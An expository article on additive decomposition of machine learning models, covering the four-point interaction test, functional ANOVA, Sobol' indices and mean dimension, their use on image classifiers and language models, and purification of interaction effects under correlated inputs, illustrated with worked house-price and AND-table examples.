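# Additive decomposition of learned functions: how it works, how the parts are recovered, and when it fails

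## What an additive function is and why its parts can be read

Additive decomposition describes a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on one input or a few. Statisticians have used it since the 1980s to build predictive models that a person can inspect. Machine learning researchers also start with an existing model whose workings nobody can follow and look for a sum that describes it.

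A model is a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. A program that estimates house prices takes in values such as the floor area, the distance to the city centre and the year of construction, and returns one number. *Functional Decomposition*, a textbook chapter on the method, treats every supervised machine learning model as a map from a list of input values to a prediction or a score. The function is "learned" because an algorithm fitted it to examples (here, past sales), where a person might otherwise have written a formula.

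A function of one input can be drawn as a curve, and a function of two as a heat map. A function of ten inputs can't be drawn this way, and a table of its values would be too large to read. With ten values per input, the table has 10^10 cells, which would take more than three hundred years to read at one cell a second. It is also too large to fill from data. If the examples are spread evenly over the ranges of all ten inputs, a box around one point that holds a tenth of them covers about 80% of the range of every input, so the average inside the box reveals little about the point in the middle. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, give it as a reason to build the function from one-input pieces instead, although this introduces some error when the true function has another form. Ten curves with ten values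 each need only 100 numbers, plus a constant.

### The additive model

An *additive model* is a model whose output is a constant plus a sum of functions of one input each. With ten inputs it has the form

f(x₁, …, x₁₀) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀).

Each of the one-input functions is called a *shape function*, or sometimes a "component function", and gives its input's contribution at each value of that input. It can take almost any form. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) lists smoothing splines, polynomials and neural networks among the options. Much software divides each continuous input into bins, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes, so the shape function is a step function with one value per bin.

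Take a model of house prices, in thousands of euros, with two inputs. The constant is 300. The shape function for floor area is −90 at 60 m², +20 at 100 m² and +70 at 140 m². The shape function for distance to the centre is +60 at 1 km, −10 at 5 km and −50 at 15 km. A house of 100 m² at 5 km therefore costs 300 + 20 − 10 = 310. The nine possible prices are these:

| Floor area | 1 km | 5 km | 15 km |
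|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 270 | 200 | 160 |
| 100 m² | 380 | 310 | 270 |
| 140 m² | 430 | 360 | 320 |

The level of each curve is partly a convention. Adding 10 to all three area values and subtracting 10 from all three distance values leaves every price in the table unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues point out that additive models in general have this ambiguity. The usual remedy, adopted in *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986), is to shift each shape function until its average is zero and adjust the constant to compensate. The house-price curves already follow that rule if all nine cells count equally, so the constant of 300 is the average price and "+20" means 20 above average. Differences along a curve don't depend on the choice of level, so going from 60 to 100 m² always adds 110.

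### Interaction and the four-point test

Not every price table has this form, and a simple check separates those that do from those that do not. Two inputs *interact* if the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other; Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, uses this definition. To turn it into arithmetic, pick two values a and a′ of the first input and two values b and b′ of the second, and compute

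f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

The first two terms are the effect of changing the first input from a′ to a while the second is fixed at b. The last two subtract the effect of the same change at b′. The result is zero for every choice of the four values if and only if the inputs do not interact.

If f is a constant plus a function of the first input plus a function of the second, the expression is zero because each term is added as often as it is subtracted. Conversely, fix reference values a′ and b′ and suppose the expression is zero for every a and b. Rearranging gives f(a, b) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′), which is a function of a alone plus a function of b alone minus a constant. One row and one column therefore determine the entire table. Varando, Bielza and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers*, prove the equivalence for both single inputs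 and groups of inputs, when the inputs have finitely many values. They also prove that if the expression is zero everywhere for one pair of reference values, it is zero everywhere for every other pair, so a three-by-three table needs only four checks.

In the table above, the corners give 430 − 270 − 320 + 160 = 0, and the other checks come out the same way. Now suppose that each house costs its floor area times a local price per square metre, which is 5 thousand euros at 1 km, 4 thousand at 5 km and 3 thousand at 15 km:

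| Floor area | 1 km | 5 km | 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| 100 m² | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 140 m² | 700 | 560 | 420 |

The corners now give 700 − 300 − 420 + 180 = 160. The extra 80 m² are worth 400 near the centre and 240 on the outskirts, and no pair of shape functions can reproduce that difference.

With more than two inputs, the test is applied to one pair at a time, with the other inputs held fixed. A pair passes only if the result is zero at every setting of those other inputs. If all pairs pass (45 pairs for ten inputs), the whole function is additive. For smooth functions of numeric inputs, Friedman also gives an equivalent condition, which is that the mixed second derivative with respect to the two inputs is zero everywhere.

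Larger groups of inputs can interact too. An *interaction* is the part of a function of several inputs that no sum of functions of fewer of them can reproduce. The functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, one-input effects and interactions, makes that part unique. The additive model is restrictive because each of its terms can use only one input. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) defines models whose terms can use up to n inputs at a time, and when n equals the total number of inputs, every function fits the definition.

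People easily confuse interaction with correlation. Large houses may be rare near the centre, which is a fact about the housing stock and leaves both price tables as they are. As *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes, neither property implies the other. The four-point test involves no data at all, only the function. (Correlation does cause serious trouble later, when somebody has to estimate the shapes or divide an interaction between the inputs.)

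### Why additivity permits reading

In an additive model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so a chart of one shape function is useful on its own. In the first price table, going from 100 to 140 m² adds 50 whether the house is at 1 km or 15 km, so a reader can take the 50 from the area curve without knowing the distance. Buja and colleagues note that additive models inherit this property from linear regression, and consider it the stronger of their two reasons for using them. When several inputs change, the total effect is the sum of their separate effects.

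The charts also give an exact account of how the model computes a prediction, according to *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022). Someone with the ten curves and the constant can calculate the program's output by hand.

*Functional Decomposition* uses a running example that is not additive, 2 + e^x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. Raising x₂ by one unit changes the output by x₁ − 1, so the output falls by 1 when x₁ is 0 and rises by 2 when x₁ is 3. A single curve for x₂ has only one slope at each point, so its slope would have the wrong sign for some values of x₁.

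One input's curve can be exact even if the function as a whole is not additive. Friedman calls a function additive *in* an input if that input interacts with no other, and constructs an example with eight inputs. Seven of them enter through products and sines of products, in groups of two or three. The remaining input, x₃, enters only through the term 7x₃², so its curve is a parabola whatever values the others take.

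### The link and the scale of the sum

Some outputs have limits that a plain sum can exceed. A probability, for example, must stay between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, Hastie and Tibshirani therefore model the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, as a constant plus shape functions. The function that converts the expected output to the scale of the sum is the *link*, and an additive model with a link is a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. To get a prediction, one applies the inverse of the link to the sum. According to *Additive Model Boosting* (2025), the two most common inverses are the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns log-odds into probabilities, and the exponential, which turns the sum into an expected count.

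Each part can then be read separately on the scale of the sum, but in general not on other scales. Suppose a model predicts whether a house sells within a month, and a garden adds 1 to the log-odds. The garden raises the probability from 50% to 73% for a house that starts at log-odds 0, but only from 95% to 98% for a house that starts at 3. The four-point test gives 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 in log-odds, but 0.98 − 0.95 − 0.73 + 0.50, or about −0.20, in probabilities. Because the link preserves the order of its values, a garden still raises the probability for every house, by an amount that depends on the house's starting log-odds.

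Changing the scale can also make a function additive. The second price table fails the test in euros but passes it in logarithms, because each price is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so log 700 − log 300 − log 420 + log 180 is exactly zero. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends on the scale as well as the function. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) lets the user decompose either the prediction itself or a link-transformed version of it.

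### Two things an additive model is not

Every linear model is additive, but an additive model need not be linear. Linear regression restricts every shape function to a straight line, so each extra square metre adds the same amount to the price. In the first price table, going from 60 to 100 m² adds 110 and going from 100 to 140 m² adds 50, which no straight line can match. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places linear models inside additive models, and additive models inside GAMs. The inner classes are simpler because they allow less curvature, and none of the three allows interactions.

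A *feature attribution* is a single number for how much an input contributed, usually to one prediction. For the 100 m² house at 5 km, the attribution of floor area is +20. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that an attribution is one point on the shape function, which covers the input's whole range. You can read the attribution for any house from the curve, but you can't tell from the +20 alone what another 20 m² would be worth, or even whether it would raise the price.

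### Black boxes and surrogates

Many of the most accurate models are not additive, or are not known to be. They are commonly called *black boxes*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. The difference matters little for decomposition as long as one can query the model. Here, a black box is a fitted model that returns an output for any input but whose computation is unreadable.

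One way to describe a black box is to fit a simpler model, a *surrogate*, to its outputs. A surrogate can be judged by its *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs, or by its *accuracy*, which is how well it predicts the true outcome. If the black box values a house at 400, the surrogate values it at 390, and the house sells for 350, the surrogate is off by 10 when judged on fidelity and by 40 when judged on accuracy. Tan and colleagues measure both for additive surrogates trained on the outputs of neural networks, a procedure known as distillation. Fidelity is the relevant measure for understanding the black box, since a surrogate that corrects the black box's errors misdescribes it.

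Additive structure is used in two separate tasks. An analyst can fit an additive model directly to data, in which case the curves are the model, or try to recover additive parts from a model that already exists. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) likewise lists designing a transparent model and explaining an opaque one as distinct problems.

The second task would be trivial if black boxes were exactly additive. With ten inputs of ten values each, one query at a reference point and nine more along each input would be enough, for a total of 91 queries instead of 10^10. The same argument lets us rebuild an additive table from one row and one column, but it fails when inputs interact. In the second price table, going from 60 to 140 m² adds 400 to the price at 1 km but 240 at 15 km. Cuts at these two distances therefore give different curves for size, and each curve correctly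 describes the function along its own cut.

A less arbitrary target is the additive function closest to the original. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, defines this as the additive function with the smallest average squared difference from the original, so the two are the same whenever the original is additive. The average is taken over the distribution of the inputs, so the best curves for a city's small central flats may differ from the best curves for its suburbs, even if the same pricing function applies to both.

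## Splitting any function into main effects and interactions

When the inputs are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others, the closest additive function has an explicit formula. It comes from the *functional ANOVA* (short for "analysis of variance"), whose one-input parts are called *main effects*. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948 for a class of estimators, and Ilya Sobol' proposed it in 1969 for numerical integration (Hoyt and Owen, 2020, *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*).

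### Averaging out the other inputs

The constant is the average of the function over the whole input distribution. The main effect of an input is the average output with that input fixed and all others free to vary, minus the constant. For a pair of inputs, one fixes both, averages over the rest, and subtracts the constant and the two main effects. In general, the component for a set u of inputs is

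f_u(x_u) = E[f(x) | x_u] − Σ f_v(x_v).

Here E[f(x) | x_u] is the average of f over the inputs outside u, and the sum runs over every proper subset v of u, including the empty set, whose component is the constant. When u contains every input, there is nothing left to average, so its component is f minus all the other components. The components therefore add up to f exactly.

Consider the second price table, in which each house costs its floor area times a local price per square metre, and give all nine cells equal weight. The average price is 400. The three rows average 240, 400 and 560, so the main effect of floor area is −160, 0 and +160. The columns average 500, 400 and 300, so the main effect of distance is +100, 0 and −100. For 140 m² at 1 km these give 400 + 160 + 100 = 660, but the table has 700, so the interaction there is +40. The full interaction looks like this:

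| Floor area | 1 km | 5 km | 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| 100 m² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 m² | +40 | 0 | −40 |

The decomposition has one component for every subset of the inputs, so a function of d inputs has 2^d components. A function of ten inputs has 1,024 components: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions of three or more inputs.

Such a split can also be made without averaging, for instance by setting the other inputs to zero and building the components from the resulting slices of the function. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, rule this out by requiring that a decomposition agree with the averages whenever the inputs are independent, although they concede that it is debatable whether such a strong requirement is needed.

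### Why the variances add up

Every row and every column of the interaction table sums to zero. More generally, every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for three inputs and deduce that any two different components are *orthogonal*, meaning that their product averages to zero.

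The deduction is short. Of two different components, at least one depends on an input that the other lacks. Average the product over that input first. The component without it behaves like a constant and the component with it averages to zero, so the product does too. This step needs independence, because otherwise fixing the other inputs would change the distribution of the one being averaged. (Correlated inputs break the argument and make the split ambiguous.)

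The variance of a function is its average squared distance from its mean. For f, this is the average of the squared sum of the non-constant components. The cross terms in that square average to zero because the components are orthogonal, so the variance of f is the sum of the components' variances. In the price table, floor area accounts for 69.8% of the variance, distance for 27.3% and the interaction for 2.9%.

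### The best additive approximation

Orthogonality also identifies the closest additive function. Let A be the constant plus the main effects, and R the sum of all the interactions, so that f = A + R. Let g be any additive function. The error of g is

f − g = R + (A − g).

The bracket is a constant plus functions of one input each. Every interaction has at least one input that a given one-input function lacks, so by the same averaging step R is orthogonal to the bracket. The average squared error is therefore

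E[(f − g)²] = E[R²] + E[(A − g)²].

The first term doesn't depend on g, and the second is zero only when g equals A. Therefore, the constant plus the main effects is the closest additive function in Stone's sense, and the interactions are its error.

The *additive share* of a function is the fraction of its variance that this best approximation explains, which is the main effects' share of the total. For the price table it is 97.1%, even though the four-point test found a discrepancy of 160 thousand euros in the same table. The best additive approximation is wrong by 40 thousand euros in each corner; for example, it values a 300 thousand euro flat at 340 thousand. The additive share is still high because these errors are small compared with the spread of prices across the table. But it is an average, so it does not limit the worst error.

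### One formula on two input ranges

The product x₁x₂ is a simple function with an interaction. Suppose first that the inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The average of the product is then 1/4. With x₁ fixed, the average over x₂ is x₁/2, and subtracting the overall average gives the main effect of x₁, x₁/2 − 1/4. By symmetry, the main effect of x₂ is x₂/2 − 1/4. Subtracting the overall average and both main effects from x₁x₂ leaves the interaction, (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2).

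A uniform input on [0, 1] has variance 1/12. Each main effect therefore has variance ¼ × 1/12 = 1/48, and the interaction has variance 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The total is 3/144 + 3/144 + 1/144 = 7/144, so the main effects, captured by the function x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, explain 6/7, or about 86%, of the variance of the product x₁x₂.

Now let both inputs be uniform on [−1, 1]. For any fixed x₁, the average of x₁x₂ over x₂ is 0, and the same holds with the inputs swapped, so both main effects are zero. The interaction is x₁x₂ itself, with variance 1/9. The additive share is therefore 0, and the best additive approximation is the constant 0. A chart of either main effect is a flat line, although changing x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1. These changes cancel in the average.

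The interaction is no stronger on the second range, because the four-point test on a product gives (a − a′)(b − b′) wherever the four points lie. The size of the main effects relative to the interaction does change, because it depends on how far the inputs lie from zero. If both inputs are uniform on an interval with centre m and half-width h, the additive share is 6m²/(6m² + h²), which is 99.96% on the interval from 9.5 to 10.5.

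How additive a model is depends on the input distribution, unless the model is exactly additive, in which case its additive share is 1 under any distribution of independent inputs. The same formula can be almost entirely additive for one population of inputs and not at all additive for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the corresponding point about learning theory, that changing the distribution changes which functions are orthogonal and can change which features count as low-order.

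### Sobol' indices and the mean dimension

Nobody can list 2^d components when d is large, so analysts summarise them. *Sobol' indices* measure how much of the variance involves a given input. The lower index of an input is the variance of its main effect. The upper index adds the variances of all interactions that contain the input. Dividing the upper index by the variance of f gives the *total index*. For x₁x₂ on [0, 1], each input has a lower index of 1/48 and an upper index of 1/48 + 1/144 = 1/36. As fractions of the total variance, these are 3/7 and 4/7.

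The *mean dimension* is the average number of inputs per component, with each component weighted by its share of the variance:

ν = Σ |u| · Var(f_u) / Var(f),

where |u| is the number of inputs in the set u. It is 1 for an additive function and d for a function that consists of a single interaction among all d inputs. The product has mean dimension 1 × 6/7 + 2 × 1/7 = 8/7 on [0, 1], and 2 on [−1, 1].

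The mean dimension is the sum of the d total indices, so it can be computed without a separate term for every non-empty subset. A component with three inputs is included in the total indices of exactly those three inputs, so the sum counts it three times, which is its weight in the mean dimension. For the product on [0, 1], both total indices are 4/7, and their sum is 8/7, as before.

Each index can also be estimated using only queries to the function, so the function can be a black box. To estimate the upper index of input j, we draw a random input point, redraw only input j, and record the change in the output. Components that don't contain j cancel out of the difference. The average squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is twice its variance, so half the average squared change is the upper index of j. In the product, redrawing x₁ changes the output by x₂ times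 the change in x₁. The average square of this change is 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, and half of that is 1/36, as before.

Hoyt and Owen compare three ways of organising the queries when each input needs N such pairs of points:

- The naive scheme draws fresh pairs for every input and makes 2Nd queries.
- The radial scheme compares each starting point with d copies, each of which has one input redrawn, and makes N(d + 1) queries.
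- The "winding stairs" scheme changes the inputs in turn, so that each new point is the starting point for the next change, and makes Nd + 1 queries.

Reusing outputs saves queries but can make the errors of the d estimates correlated. For an additive function, the naive and radial schemes are equally precise, so the naive scheme wastes nearly half its queries. For a product of d independent standard normal inputs, the radial scheme's variance is about 2d/3 times the naive scheme's when d is large, which more than cancels the saving.

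### A digit classifier with 784 inputs

In 2020 Hoyt and Owen applied these estimators to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its inputs are the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits, and a final softmax step converts the scores to probabilities. It classified 98.5% of 10,000 held-out images correctly. The decomposition has a component for each of more than 10^236 sets of pixels, but the mean dimension can be computed from only 784 indices, one per pixel.

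The functional ANOVA requires independent inputs, so Hoyt and Owen drew every pixel separately. They used 13 distributions: black or white at random, a uniform grey value, the values that each pixel takes across all the images, and the values it takes in images of one particular digit (ten versions). The mean dimensions came out as follows, with each range covering the ten outputs:

| How the pixels were drawn | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
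|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–18.69, and 936 for digit 1 |
| Uniform grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–9.90, and 4,109 for digit 1 |
| Values from all images | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| Values from images of one digit | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

The two huge values are impossible because a function of 784 inputs can't have a mean dimension above 784. Under those two distributions, the predicted probability of a 1 hardly varied, and dividing by a tiny variance made the estimates useless. The 130 values computed before the softmax all lie between 1.35 and 1.92 (the paper's abstract gives the upper end as 2.0).

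The jump at the softmax also depends on the scale. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, which turns sums into products, and then divides by the total. Hoyt and Owen point out that products can have very high mean dimensions.

### Is a mean dimension below 2 "nearly additive"?

The mean dimensions of the ten scores, which range from 1.35 to 1.92, are too high to guarantee that the scores are almost sums of one-pixel functions. Let s be the additive share. Everything outside the main effects involves at least two inputs, so the mean dimension ν is at least s + 2(1 − s), which means that s is at least 2 − ν. For the highest mean dimension, 1.92, this guarantees an additive share of only 8%, which is the actual share if all the interactions are between pairs of pixels. The same mean dimension could also come from main effects with 77% of the variance and five-pixel interactions with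 23%, or from an additive share of 99.9% and a tiny interaction among all 784 pixels. Even the lowest mean dimension, 1.35, guarantees an additive share of only 65%.

The inference does work when the mean dimension is very close to 1. Hoyt and Owen found such a mean dimension for the distance of a point from the origin, √(x₁² + … + x_d²), with independent normal inputs. The square root makes all the inputs interact, but under that distribution the function is almost a sum of functions of single inputs.

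For the digit classifier, Hoyt and Owen conclude more cautiously that low-order components dominate the scores and that interactions of 100 or more pixels cannot be large. A component with at least 100 inputs raises the mean dimension above 1 by at least 99 times its share of the variance, so at a mean dimension of 1.92 all such components together hold less than 1% of the variance. This is a real finding for a function of 784 inputs, but it only rules out large contributions from interactions among very many pixels. Showing that the function is nearly additive would require summing the lower indices, which measure the main effects directly.

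The input distribution is a second problem. Drawing each pixel separately from images of sevens puts ink where sevens tend to have it but doesn't form a stroke. Hoyt and Owen note that real digits occupy a very small part of the space of possible images, and that ways around the independence assumption would be valuable. All 13 distributions they tried have independent pixels, so the similar results across them, which they find somewhat reassuring, are weak evidence about what the network does with real handwriting. A much milder change of distribution took the product x₁x₂ from mostly additive to not additive at all.

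### Larger networks and language models

In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) measured the mean dimension of larger image classifiers, trained on 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object. To reduce the problem of dependence, they re-expressed each image in uncorrelated coordinates, each a weighted combination of pixels, and then swapped one coordinate at a time between images. The mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early design, 5.55 for the 121-layer DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for the 101-layer ResNet-101. Among ResNets, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, and stayed near 8 for deeper ones.

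These values are far below the 3,072 inputs, but they can't be compared with the digit results to show a trend, because here the interactions are between combinations of pixels and the output is the negative log probability of the correct class, computed after the softmax. The coordinates are also uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. When the mean dimension is above 2, the guaranteed minimum additive share is zero, so the results don't show how additive these networks are.

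A larger network does not always have a higher mean dimension. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) varied the number of units per layer and measured mean dimension on random inputs of −1 and 1. It peaked at about the size where a network could just fit all its training examples, then fell as the network grew further. This happened both in a two-layer network trained on digits and in an 18-layer ResNet trained on the colour photographs.

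The decomposition can be calculated exactly for a language model if only a few parts of a prompt vary. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, evaluated every version of prompts with ten two-option slots. In one 7-billion-parameter model, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance of the log-odds between two answers, and main effects and pairs together accounted for 96.8%. The 87.3% is an additive share in the strict sense, but only for those slots and options. Work on masking, where each input is a word that is either present or hidden, also finds mostly low-order structure. *SPEX* (2025) reports that the resulting functions have few large components, most of which involve few inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that large higher-order interactions tend to occur with large components for subsets of the same inputs.

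Some tasks rule out that pattern. Arora and colleagues gave language models prompts with three months and had them supply a fourth, as long after the third as the second is after the first. For example, January, March and May give July. If the three given months vary independently and uniformly, knowing any two of them leaves all twelve answers equally likely. A function of the answer alone therefore has no main effects and no pairwise interactions, just as x₁x₂ has no main effects on [−1, 1].

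Arora and colleagues applied the functional ANOVA to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B over all 1,728 combinations of months. After layer 17 of 32, subtracting the three-way interaction from the activations at the last position of the prompt sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Keeping only that interaction and the mean raised accuracy above that of the unmodified model. An additive approximation of those activations would have discarded the interaction, which the model needed for its accuracy.

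## Why correlated inputs make the split ambiguous

The classical functional ANOVA gives every function exactly one set of main effects and interactions, but it assumes that the inputs are independent. In most data the inputs are correlated, and different ways of averaging then produce different curves for the same model. Even before any averaging, a fitted model with interaction terms does not determine a unique set of main effects.

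### One function, contradictory plots

Suppose a model has a term for a pair of inputs as well as one for each input:

f(x₁, x₂) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Adding a function of x₁ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₁₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. The terms are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even complete knowledge of the model's outputs would not determine them.

Logical AND is a small example. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One analyst could set both main effects to zero and put the whole function into the pair term, which suggests that neither input has an effect by itself. Another could let each input add 1 and use a pair term of −1 whenever at least one input is 1, which suggests that each input raises the output and their interaction lowers it. Both versions give the correct output for all four input combinations.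 Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, draw four such versions of one function and call their interpretations contradictory.

Ordinary regression has a similar problem. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to have only an interaction. Moving the zero point of each input turns the first form into the second.

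Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assigning as much of the function as possible to the main effects. The remainder is the *pure interaction*, which is the interaction term of the functional ANOVA. They compute it for a fitted model by moving effects out of the pair terms until no more can be moved.

### Purifying the AND table

Their algorithm, called purification, works on tables, so it applies to any model that is constant within bins, such as a sum of decision trees. Each cell has a weight, which is the share of cases that fall into it. For a pair of inputs the steps are as follows:

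1. Take the weighted average of each row of the pair table, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's input.
2. Do the same with each column and the other input.
3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the weighted average of each main effect into the constant.

Every subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions never change. If the model has terms with three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with the terms that have the most inputs and works down.

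If we put AND entirely into the pair table, with x₁ as the row and equal weight on all four cells, the rows average 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 and 0 in the upper row and −0.5 and 0.5 in the lower row. The columns then average −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those leaves +0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ. All rows and columns average zero after this one pass, so no more are needed. Each main effect rises by 0.5 when its input goes from 0 to 1.

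Now suppose that 70% of cases have both inputs at 0 and that each of the other three cells holds 10%. The rows again average 0 and 0.5. After these are subtracted, the columns average −0.0625 and 0.25, because the cell with two zeros holds most of the weight in its column. Subtracting the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again, at about 0.023 and −0.094. Moving these into the main effect of x₁ reduces its step from 0.5 to 0.383, and further rounds reduce it to 0.364.

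The table gives the result for these two sets of weights and two others. The "step" is the rise in either main effect when its input goes from 0 to 1.

| Weights of cells (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Constant | Step | Pure interaction in the same cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.364 | +0.045, −0.318, −0.318, +0.318 |
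| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1, −0.4, −0.4, +0.1 |
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | +0.04, −0.16, −0.16, +0.64 |

All four rows describe the same function. Correlation alone does not always change the main effects. With weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the inputs have a correlation of 0.6, and the step is still 0.5. In the last row the inputs are independent, and each equals 1 in 20% of cases, just as with the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing the correlation while keeping how often each input equals 1 therefore changes the step from 0.364 to 0.2.

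Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to be moved at least halves with each iteration, and that one pass is enough if the weights are equal along the rows or the columns. In their simulations, almost all of it moved in the first iteration.

### How much the plots change on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified two types of model fitted to several well-known datasets. The first was a sum of decision trees with two splits each, which can form pair terms but is not designed to favor main effects. The second was the GA2M, a generalized additive model with selected pair terms. Its fitting procedure estimates the main effects first so that the pair terms absorb less of them.

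In a tree model of California house prices, the unpurified chart of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas caused this artefact, and purification removed it. The artefact did not affect predictions for real districts, since none are in the ocean, but it would have misled a reader of the chart.

They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a score of defendants' risk of reoffending that guides bail decisions. Many main effects read directly from the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in GAMs and purified pair models. An auditor who reads the raw terms could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong. The strength of the purified effects also varied with the weights, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the weights changed any signs.

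In models that predict death in intensive care, purification hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age. It considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that takes part in many of the model's interactions, and that curve's shape near a value of 50 depended on the weights. So fitting the main effects first helps but does not make purification unnecessary. Some purified curves were also rougher than the originals. Since the predictions were the same, the roughness must have been in the pair terms before purification.

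The same ambiguity can distort an experiment before anyone fits a model. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genetic variants, and the results looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues later purified the formulas that generated the test data. The "interaction only" formula had main effects of 0.5, and the "synergistic" formula had main effects of 1.5. Both had a pure interaction of 0.25. They conclude that the forests did find interactions, more readily between variants with strong main effects.

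### Hierarchical orthogonality

Purification needs a target that exists and is unique. For independent inputs, the classical decomposition provides one, and its components are mutually orthogonal. Correlated inputs rule out this orthogonality even for simple functions. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the obvious components of x₁ + x₂ are correlated too, so requiring orthogonality would exclude them.

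*The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (Stone, 1994) therefore used a weaker condition, now known as *hierarchical orthogonality*. Each component must be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. For example, the pair term for x₁ and x₂ must be orthogonal to all functions of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (Hooker, 2007) turned this into an optimisation problem, known as the generalized functional ANOVA, which finds the components that reproduce the function with the least squared error, subject to hierarchical orthogonality. Requiring rows and columns to average zero, as in the AND table, is this condition for two inputs.

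The classical formula doesn't satisfy it. With the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, AND averages 0 among cases with x₁ = 0 and 0.5 among cases with x₁ = 1, so the formula gives a step of 0.5 instead of 0.364. It overstates the step because x₂ is 1 in only an eighth of the cases with x₁ = 0 but in half of those with x₁ = 1, so part of the difference is due to x₂. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two decompositions agree for every function only if the inputs are independent.

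Without full orthogonality, the component variances no longer add up to the total variance, so they can't serve directly as the weights in a mean dimension. In the same example, the variances of the two main effects together make up 47% of the variance of AND, the interaction's variance makes up 35%, and the remaining 18% is covariance between the main effects. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore give each component two numbers, a structural contribution (its variance) and a correlative one (its covariances with other components).

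With three or more inputs, the constant plus the main effects may also no longer be the closest additive function. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₃ equal their product 90% of the time. The function x₁x₂ is then a pure interaction, and its main effects are all zero. Yet the additive function 0.8x₃ explains 64% of its variance. A least-squares additive surrogate would therefore include an effect for x₃, which the original function does not use.

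### When the decomposition exists and is unique

Early proofs required the probability density of the inputs to stay between two positive bounds everywhere in a box. A housing dataset with no large houses near the city centre violates this condition, because some combinations of size and location inside the box have zero density.

Il Idrissi and colleagues replace it with two conditions on the dependence between inputs:

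- **No perfect functional dependence.** Information shared by two groups of inputs must come from the inputs that the groups have in common. In particular, no group may determine another group exactly unless it contains it. Floor area in square metres and floor area in square feet can't both be inputs.
- **No degenerate statistical dependence.** For any two groups, take the highest correlation that a function of one can have with a function of the other, after removing whatever depends only on shared information. Put the negatives of these numbers into a matrix with ones on the diagonal. The matrix must be positive definite, which implies that every such correlation is below 1.

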